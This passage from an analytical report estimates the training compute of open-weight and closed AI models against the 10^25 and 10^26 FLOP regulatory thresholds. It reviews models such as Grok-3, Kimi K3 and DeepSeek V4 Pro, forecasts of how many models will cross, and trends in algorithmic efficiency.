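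Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, so the number of open models above the threshold in mid-2025 could have been higher than the list suggests. It could also have been lower by one if Mistral Large 2 doesn't belong on the list.

The method is of little help with the open models of 2026. Epoch doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, because their scores reflect that computation as well as their training. K3, the largest open model of the summer, always has its "thinking" mode on, according to *Kimi K3*, the Moonshot AI page that accompanies its weights. To estimate the training compute of a model like this, outsiders need to know how many active parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on.

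### Grok-3 and the 10^26 threshold

Only two models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and both are closed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch labels that figure speculative, and the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch labels "high-precision".

Two estimates put Grok-3's training compute well above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate is about 15 times its Grok-2 figure of 3.0 × 10^25. xAI claimed to have used ten times as much computing power as for Grok-2, on about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. That would put Grok-3 at 3.0 × 10^26, three times the American threshold. If xAI published the weights, Grok-3 would almost certainly be the first open-weight model above 10^26.

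Musk has said more than once that xAI will make Grok-3 openly available. When xAI released Grok-2 in August 2025, he said Grok-3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026, he answered "Yes" on X when asked about making Grok-3 openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). xAI had made a similar commitment for Grok-2 when it launched Grok-3 in February 2025. It said it would open Grok-2 as soon as Grok-3 was stable, which it expected to take a few months, and it released Grok-2 six months later.

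There seems to be no report that the weights were released by December 2026, ten months after the date he had given. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that SpaceX bought xAI in February and that Musk said in May it would become SpaceXAI. In July SpaceXAI did open the source code of Grok Build, a command-line tool for writing software, according to *Исходный код Grok Build Илона Маска открыли для всех. Лимиты сброшены* (2026). People can inspect and improve the tool, but the code doesn't include the parameters of the models behind it.

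Musk kept a similar promise about Grok-2 late, so a release is still possible. But on the available evidence, no open-weight model has crossed 10^26 FLOP, 22 months after the closed model Grok-3 crossed that threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, the gap between the closed GPT-4 and the open Nemotron-4 was 15 months.

### Why a trillion parameters can take less than 10^25 FLOP

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 uses only 32 billion parameters per token, so its main training run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the American threshold. K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took about a thirteenth of the compute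 to train.

The saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. For each token, a small component called a router scores the model's sub-networks, or experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The others don't contribute to the prediction, so the backward pass computes no updates for them either. Different tokens go to different experts, so all of them learn something over trillions of tokens.

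Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, or fewer than 2%. The share of active parameters is higher, at 3.7%, because every token also passes through two shared experts and the attention layers, which relate it to earlier tokens.

A developer can therefore enlarge a model with almost no additional training compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how South Korea's SK Telecom raised the number of experts in the new version of its model from 192 to 256 but kept the number used for each token the same. Total parameters rose to 688 billion, while active parameters stayed at 33 billion. The extra experts require more memory and more data movement between chips, but the formula for training compute doesn't change.

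The Japanese project LLM-jp trained two kinds of model on the same data, roughly 10.5 trillion tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 32 billion, of which about 3 billion are active. The dense model took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the mixture of experts about 1.9 × 10^23, so the model with four times the parameters needed less than half the compute.

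The project also published enough detail to check its token count. In the first phase, the dense model went through 3 million updates, each on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which multiplies out to the reported 6.3 trillion tokens.

### The large releases of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month under its own Kimi K3 License. It calls K3 the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At launch, Moonshot had not disclosed how many of those parameters were active, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, so outsiders could not tell where K3 stood relative to the thresholds in the few days before the weights came out. If K3 were fully dense and trained on as many tokens as K2, its training would have taken 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

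The answer came with the model card, which gives 104 billion active parameters. The card doesn't give the number of training tokens, but the formula shows how many it would take for K3 and several other large models to reach each threshold:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
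| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 51 trillion | 510 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

Kimi K3 probably crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as for K2, the main training run took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. But larger models usually get more data. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, K3 was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The trend in open models favours the higher figure. Their tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to an August 2025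 entry in Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models*.

Training after the main run also counts, and K3 had a lot of it. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. Moonshot also created a total of 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. These are isolated virtual machines in which the model could practise using software. Some of this later training might fall under the European Commission's exclusion for parent models, but even a small part of it would push K3 over 10^25 FLOP if the main run stopped just short.

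K3 is well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, unless its reinforcement learning took several times as much compute as its main training run. It would need to train on 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than ten times as many as K2 used.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek V4 Pro has crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It has more than twice as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but its active parameters rose only from 37 billion to 49 billion. With V3's ratio of data to active parameters, it would have trained on about 20 trillion tokens and used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With 34 trillion tokens, it would reach the threshold. Both amounts of data are ordinary for a large model in 2026, so the parameter counts alone can't determine whether it crossed.

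Some other recent models are almost certainly below 10^25 FLOP. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces an open-source model, different from Kimi K2, with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. For *Motif 3* (2026), we know the amount of training data, about 12.5 trillion tokens, so the model would have to use 133 billion parameters per token to reach the threshold, more than Kimi K3 does.

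Developers split text into tokens differently, so their token counts aren't directly comparable. Motif's tokens are long. According to the Motif report, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes its developers tried. The formula needs the model's own count, because the model does its calculations once per token, however long that token is. Using 15 trillion for Motif would overstate its compute by a fifth.

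If developers kept K2's ratio of training data to active parameters, a model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 59 billion active parameters and 10^26 at about 186 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has just under 59 billion active parameters, and Kimi K3 has well over that. Apart from Llama 3.1, no open model in the table comes near 186 billion. Llama 3.1 is dense and was trained on far less data for its size.

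Developers choose between these designs partly for strategic reasons. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues in its report that open developers have spent two years improving what happens after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot thinks the gap to closed models will widen unless open developers also scale up the main run. DeepSeek focused more on reducing the compute needed to process long inputs. Developers who follow DeepSeek could stay under 10^25 FLOP for some time, even if they can afford more.

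Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are only two of the year's large open releases, so the count of four or five open models above 10^25 FLOP is a minimum.

### Public and academic projects

No public, academic or volunteer project is known to have crossed 10^25 FLOP. The closest is Switzerland's Apertus, which came out in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
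|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5% |

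All five models are dense. BLOOM and Falcon came with licences that restrict some uses, while AI2 published OLMo 3 under Apache 2.0.

The training compute record for a publicly funded open model rose almost tenfold in the 14 months between BLOOM and Falcon 180B. Cheaper chips can't explain that increase, but funding differed too, since Falcon had the government of Abu Dhabi behind it and BLOOM had a grant of machine time. The record rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the next two years, from Falcon to Apertus. A fixed budget would buy the same increase if the cost of computation halved every 2.5 years, but the match is a coincidence because the two projects had different funders and budgets.

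Apertus would have needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 16 times as much to reach the American threshold of 10^26. If the Swiss group had the same budget for its next run and prices halved every 2.5 years, it could pass the first threshold in the first half of 2027 and the second around the end of 2035. High rental prices in 2026 make the first date optimistic for developers who rent chips, but less so for a national centre that owns them.

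Few of these projects seem to be aiming for the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the OLMo team used about a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models and got better results at that size. LLM-jp spent its compute on two small models for which Japanese-language data matters more than size. For a university group that wants others to repeat its work, a run that costs a tenth as much is often better.

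Data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. About 70% of the text used for Motif 3 came from NVIDIA's public datasets. A public project can now obtain trillions of tokens without collecting them itself, which leaves more of its budget for the training run.

### The gap in training compute between open and closed models

When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the closed model with the highest compute estimate on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That was only 1.3 times as much compute as the leading open model had used. Seven months later, Grok-3 raised that ratio to 12.

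How far the gap opened depends on whether Grok-3 is typical. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the same month, used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.7 times as much as Llama. Claude Opus 4 would have used about 4 times as much as Llama, based on a figure Epoch AI considers speculative. Epoch AI suspects that Grok-3 and its successor Grok-4 were inefficient for their size, so their compute may reflect xAI's methods more than what a frontier model required.

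Epoch concluded in April 2026, from the trend across many models, that open developers had not fallen very far behind in training compute, though the gap had grown. It found much the same for Chinese developers compared with American ones, as expected, because many of the same companies appear in both comparisons. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, the closed reasoning model R1 resembled, is typical. Epoch's researchers put R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 at about ten times that, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o.

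The largest training runs for open models have barely grown since 2024. Even the higher estimate for Kimi K3, 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1, so the largest run behind any open-weight model may still be Llama 3.1's, which finished two years earlier. If the compute of frontier runs grew fourfold a year over those two years, it rose 16-fold. Public estimates for closed models are too sparse after early 2025 to check that rate, but if the frontier grew anywhere near that fast, the largest open runs have fallen further behind in training compute.

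Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It could widen, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity could offset some of this. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, adds that Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers to serve, leaving a larger share of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, as when Moonshot ran short of computing power after launching K3 and had to pause new subscriptions.

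### Decisions to publish or withhold

Several developers trained models above 10^25 FLOP and kept them closed, so the public often got a model at that scale later than its developer could afford to train one. The decisions about which models to release had nothing to do with hardware prices. Mistral's first Large model, from February 2024, was trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company sold access to it but didn't release the weights. Five months later, it released the weights of Mistral Large 2, which took about twice as much compute. China's Zhipu AI already had a closed model, GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2024.

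In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" the same day. In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and was still in training. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 40% more than Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth would have been the largest open model by training compute if Meta had released its weights.

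Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Its next generation of models, code-named Avocado, was also expected to be closed. Shortly before Epoch AI published its account in April 2026, Meta was reported to be planning to offer open versions "eventually". Few companies could better afford to cross either threshold, but Meta's plans changed three times in under two years.

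Alibaba has published many models in its Qwen series but, according to Interconnects, has historically kept the largest ones for customers of its cloud business. In April 2026 Epoch saw signs that the company was moving further towards closed releases. But in July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba announced a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release its weights openly.

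The total parameter count gives only a rough idea of where Qwen 3.8 would fall. If Alibaba activates 3% to 4% of the parameters for each token, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do in their latest models, about 74 to 90 billion would be active. Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for its Qwen3 series in 2025, would take 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put Qwen 3.8 above the European threshold, but it can't be counted as an open model based only on a promise to release it openly.

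Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, was committed to closed models until DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and drew worldwide attention. That June, Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family under the Apache 2.0 licence, citing DeepSeek as one of its reasons. Releasing weights seemed more rewarding than it had before R1, although the price of a training run had hardly changed.

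According to Interconnects, Chinese AI companies first turned to openness because they were little known abroad and needed users, attention and feedback, above all from Silicon Valley. Free weights were the quickest way to get them. Openness now has political support too. In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech at the World AI Conference. This was the first known public position on open source from a senior Chinese leader, according to Interconnects.

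A shortage of chips can also be a reason to publish a model's weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence if other firms run its model. Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 while outside hosts serve the customers it lacks the capacity to serve. The article adds that export controls don't fully explain why Chinese developers publish weights.

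If that argument is right, cheaper compute would let a company like Moonshot train a model above 10^26 FLOP sooner. But it would also let the company serve more of its customers on its own machines, which would weaken one of its reasons for releasing the weights.

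## Projections of how many models will cross

In the spring of 2025, two research groups forecast how many AI models would pass the thresholds. Both expected more than 20 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. The public record for late 2026 contains at most three, though it has large gaps. Neither forecast separates open models from closed ones, so applying them to open developers requires an assumption about either what share of models get published or how far open developers trail the leaders.

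### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start with the world's supply of AI compute and work down to individual models:

1. They project how much computation AI will use in total each year up to 2028.
2. They assign a share of it to training, as opposed to running finished models.
3. They spread the training compute over models of different sizes, which gives the number of models at each size.

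The last step is like dividing up a budget. Suppose developers spend 10^28 FLOP on training in a year, and a fifth of it goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If those models average 3 × 10^26, there is enough compute for about seven of them. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The forecast gives the cumulative number of models above each threshold:

| Threshold | Median, end of 2026 | Median, end of 2028 | 90% interval, end of 2028 |
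|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |

At the end of 2026, just under a third of the models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also be above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the end of 2028, about half would be.

This approach depends on how developers divide their compute. If a company puts most of its training compute into one very large model instead of ten medium-sized ones, the total stays the same but fewer models pass the threshold. The approach also depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu found that final runs took only about 10% to 23% of research compute at three companies. If the training share in a forecast includes experiments and failed runs, the forecast will predict too many models.

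### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI works in the other direction, from the largest training run down to the rest. It first calculates the compute of the largest run in each year:

largest run = cost of the cluster × speed per dollar × length of the run

Its median scenario for 2030 has a $200 billion cluster. At the middle of Epoch's ranges for the H100's price and utilisation, a dollar bought about 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s in mid-2023. If that grows 1.3-fold a year, a dollar would buy about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s at the start of 2030, and the cluster would reach 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Runs would by then last about half a year, so the largest would use roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2,000 times the American threshold.

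Epoch then estimates the compute of all the other models relative to the largest one. It fits a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measures how far each model lies above or below it. The distribution has a few models near the top and many far below. Epoch adjusts the upper end of this distribution to match the number of models it expects "near the frontier", meaning those with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

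Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios. The other three (price-performance, run length and the shape of the distribution) have the same range of uncertainty in each.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
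| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The scenarios rest partly on judgement. Thirteen members of Epoch's staff gave forecasts in March 2025, and Epoch chose paths for investment and for the number of models near the frontier that roughly matched the average forecast. In the first versions, all the projected training would have used too much electricity, so Epoch cut the projected cost of the 2030 cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The figures in the table include these cuts. Even so, training in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts, roughly half of the AI capacity that Epoch expected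 the world to have in 2030.

The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, but then diverge. Epoch's median reaches 80 by 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's, even though Epoch counts only notable models.

### Why the hardware trend hardly changes the count

Epoch AI tested which inputs matter most by moving each one from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others constant, and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Hardware efficiency and run length made so little difference that Epoch called them unimportant to its predictions. Epoch's uncertainty about these two inputs spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment by 2030.

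The figure of 300 doesn't match the final scenarios, which differ by a factor of only 33. The cut to the aggressive scenario explains only a factor of two of this discrepancy. But even a factor of 33 is much larger than the uncertainty about hardware.

These factors are easier to compare when converted into years of growth in the compute of the largest run. In Epoch's median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so a 33-fold difference in investment equals about 2.3 years of growth. Epoch's estimates of how long the cost of computation takes to halve range from 1.7 to 2.95 years. After five years, a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computation at the fastest rate as at the slowest, which equals only about seven months of growth.

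The shape of the distribution and the total number of models affect the result more consistently than investment does. Replacing the distribution for 2010 with the one for 2017, for example, can change the count by up to a factor of two. The number of models near the frontier matters a great deal at first but hardly at all by 2030, because by then the frontier is far above 10^26 FLOP in every scenario and most of the models that pass the threshold are well behind it.

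That makes the later years of the projection more relevant to open developers than the earlier ones. But the sensitivity analysis describes a whole industry in which the leaders' budgets multiply every year. A volunteer project with a fixed $1 million can train larger models only as computation gets cheaper, and the same change in the hardware trend moves its date for 10^26 FLOP by nine years. The hardware trend therefore has little influence on when the first open model passes a threshold, because a company with a growing budget will probably train it, but much more influence on when a university could train one.

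### Back-tests

Epoch AI back-tested its forecasting method by using data up to 2022 to predict how many new AI models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, then comparing the predictions with what happened. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5.

These are reasonable results for predictions that spanned the arrival of large language models. However, Epoch estimated the largest run in these tests by extending the past trend in training compute, rather than building it up from investment, chip prices and run length as in its projections. The back-tests therefore support the distribution and the total number of models, but they don't test the investment forecast, which differs most between scenarios. An average error of five models also matters more at a threshold that only a few models have passed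 than at one that dozens have.

Kumar and Manning checked how well their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023. No model passed 10^25 FLOP before GPT-4 in March 2023, so this mostly tests the method at lower thresholds.

In an earlier forecast, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) predicted that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The first known model to do so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, so the prediction was slightly early.

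### The counts in late 2026

The most recent count of models above 10^25 FLOP, from Epoch AI in about mid-2025, is 33. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median projection of 77 by the end of 2026 would require 44 more in about 18 months, or 2.4 a month. That is double the average of 1.2 a month between GPT-4's release and mid-2025, but it is plausible because most of the 33 came late in that period. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22 borderline models, so the true count in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55.

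Two other reports suggest that the number has kept rising. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months. In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By comparison, the 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers. But the Commission hasn't named the companies, and receiving a request doesn't prove that a company has a model above 10^25 FLOP.

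At 10^26 FLOP, the gap between the forecast and recorded numbers of models is much wider. Epoch AI's list has two models above the American threshold, one of them speculative. Its September 2026 summary names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Counting Grok 4 separately gives at most three models, compared with forecasts of 24 and about 30.

Secrecy must explain some of this difference. Grok 4 used hardly more compute than Grok-3. If the frontier had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, the largest run by September 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. Either growth stopped or developers haven't disclosed their larger runs.

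Spending shows no sign that growth has stopped. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the $30 billion at which investment levels off in Epoch's conservative scenario. However, the $35 billion covers more than training hardware, and Anthropic may not use the whole site for one run. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over four days. Enough chips exist for dozens of such runs, but it isn't public whether developers have used them that way.

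The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has grown more slowly than the cost of the largest cluster in Epoch AI's median scenario. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. That is about 1.5-fold a year. In the median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030, or about 2.3-fold a year. Both trends can continue for a while if companies concentrate more of their chips in one place, but not indefinitely.

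Epoch AI's projection counts only notable models, meaning those that are widely cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important. Almost every model near the frontier qualifies, but most models far below it do not. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. If the frontier moves as far above 10^26 FLOP as it was above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP could be about four times the projection.

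Epoch also counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. A regulator may count more models, because under the Commission's guidelines a modified model can count as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### The open share of future models

The simplest way to adapt either forecast to open models is to multiply it by the share of models whose developers publish the weights. This works only if that share stays constant, but in past data it depends heavily on how far a threshold is below the frontier.

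In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found that 38 (47%) of the 81 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP were downloadable. Most of the 38 were below 10^24 FLOP, and the largest, Falcon 180B, had used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, so the open share above 10^25 FLOP was zero. By August 2025, Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, of which four (12%) were open. The open share above each threshold rose as the frontier moved further past it.

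The 47% open share is probably too high. Rahman and colleagues identified another 86 models that might have exceeded 10^23 FLOP but lacked confirmed training details. Developers of closed models disclose less, so many of the 86 were probably closed. If all 86 were closed and above the threshold, the open share would be 23%.

The table applies these three shares to the median forecasts:

| Forecast for all models | Open models at 12% | At 23% | At 47% |
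|---|---|---|---|
| 77 above 10^25 by the end of 2026 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 20 | 38 | 77 |
| 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 10 | 18 | 38 |
| 235 above 10^26 by 2030 | 28 | 53 | 110 |

The lowest estimate for 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is nine open models, which is compatible with the four or five identified so far because that count is a minimum. For 10^26 FLOP, even the lowest open share gives three open models, but none has appeared. If 24 models had passed 10^26 FLOP and each had an independent 12% chance of being open, the chance that none would be open is about 5%. But the chances aren't independent, because a few companies train nearly all the largest models. If those companies keep their weights closed, the open share at the frontier can stay at zero for years.

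Epoch's definition of "near the frontier" gives the same result. Ten per cent of Grok-3's compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and more than Kimi K3's likely total. No known open model has been near the frontier in this sense since February 2025, so multiplying a forecast of near-frontier models by the current open share would always give zero open models. The shares in the table are more useful for a threshold far below the frontier, as 10^26 FLOP is by 2030 in Epoch's median scenario.

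### Applying a lag to the frontier

The other way is to find when the first closed model passes a threshold and add a delay:

open crossing date = closed crossing date + lag

This method needs only one crossing instead of a full count, but it assumes that the lag is stable. At 10^23 FLOP, the first large language models date from 2020 and the first downloadable one, Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, according to Rahman and colleagues. That is a lag of about two years, compared with 15 months at 10^25. If the lag had been 15 months again at 10^26, an open model would have passed that threshold in May 2026. By December the lag had reached 22 months and was still growing.

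The lag between closed and open models stays constant only if the largest open runs grow as quickly as the largest closed ones, and they haven't. The open record rose tenfold between Falcon 180B in September 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024 but doesn't appear to have risen since. From September 2023 to late 2026, that averages about twofold a year. If the closed record grows fourfold a year and the open record twofold, each tenfold increase takes open developers 20 months longer. A 15-month lag at 10^25 FLOP then becomes 35 months at 10^26, and the first open model above 10^26 would arrive around January 2028. This date is rough because a single release by Meta accounts for all the growth in the open record. A company could also bring the date forward by publishing an old model.

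Most published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones measure capability, not compute, and give much shorter lags. Epoch AI previously estimated an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In a newer analysis, it found an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

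Using any of these lags to predict when open models will cross a compute threshold gives a wrong date. Adding four months to Grok-3's release date predicts an open model above 10^26 FLOP in June 2025, and adding ten months predicts one by the end of that year. Open developers have kept fairly close to the leaders in capability without matching their training compute.

### Forecasts about open models

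No one seems to have published a forecast of when an open-weight model will pass 10^26 FLOP. The closest is Elon Musk's promise to release Grok-3's weights, a release that is now ten months late. Other predictions about open models concern their progress or funding more generally.

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues noted Meta's commitment to publishing weights and suggested that open models would keep growing with the company's investment. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B three months later. The prediction held for about a year, until Meta turned towards closed models.

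Many experts expected the best closed models to pull further ahead because the leading American companies have far more money and chips. According to the newsletter Interconnects, whose author shared that expectation, open models have instead stayed about six months behind. He doesn't expect them to catch up, either. Epoch's estimate of the gap increased from three months to four, but that change is too small to settle whether the gap has begun to widen.

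Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run outcome for open models depends more on economics than on ability. Developers need revenue to attract investment for larger training runs, although in the newsletter's view this constraint hasn't yet slowed the growth of open models in general. It also notes that training a model near the frontier costs fairly little compared with serving it to many users. If so, a company or government that can't afford to compete with OpenAI for customers could still pay for an open model above 10^26 FLOP. The prediction is too recent to judge, but training compute would be an early way to test it. The largest open run has hardly grown in two years, which could mean that money is already a limit or that open developers have found they don't need the extra compute.

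## Whether open developers need that much compute

The largest open training runs have hardly grown since 2024, yet open models have kept improving. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released less than seven months earlier, scores 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, five times the American threshold, while K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the European one. This is an extreme case, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Still, a developer aiming for a particular level of capability may never need a run of 10^26 FLOP, however cheap compute becomes.

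### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study, tracked the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip progress, would have given an improvement of a factor of 11 over the same period.

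For language models, the most cited figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, who found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years, a tenfold fall in cost takes 8.3 years. Cheaper hardware makes a run of 10^26 FLOP more affordable, but better algorithms let a developer get an equally capable model from a smaller run, which may fall below the threshold.

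Hernandez and Brown point out that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. The two can be multiplied, unlike chip speed and price-performance, because better hardware lowers the price of an operation and better algorithms lower the number of operations needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gains at about 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, which together cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

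The project with a fixed $1 million budget would have to wait 17.8 years to afford 10^26 FLOP. But in about 3.6 years it could match the capability of today's 10^26 FLOP model, with a run of roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold estimate covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Two newer estimates, both from December 2025, are higher. They use different methods and measure somewhat different things.

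Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year. They start from a simple relationship between a model's capability score C and its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

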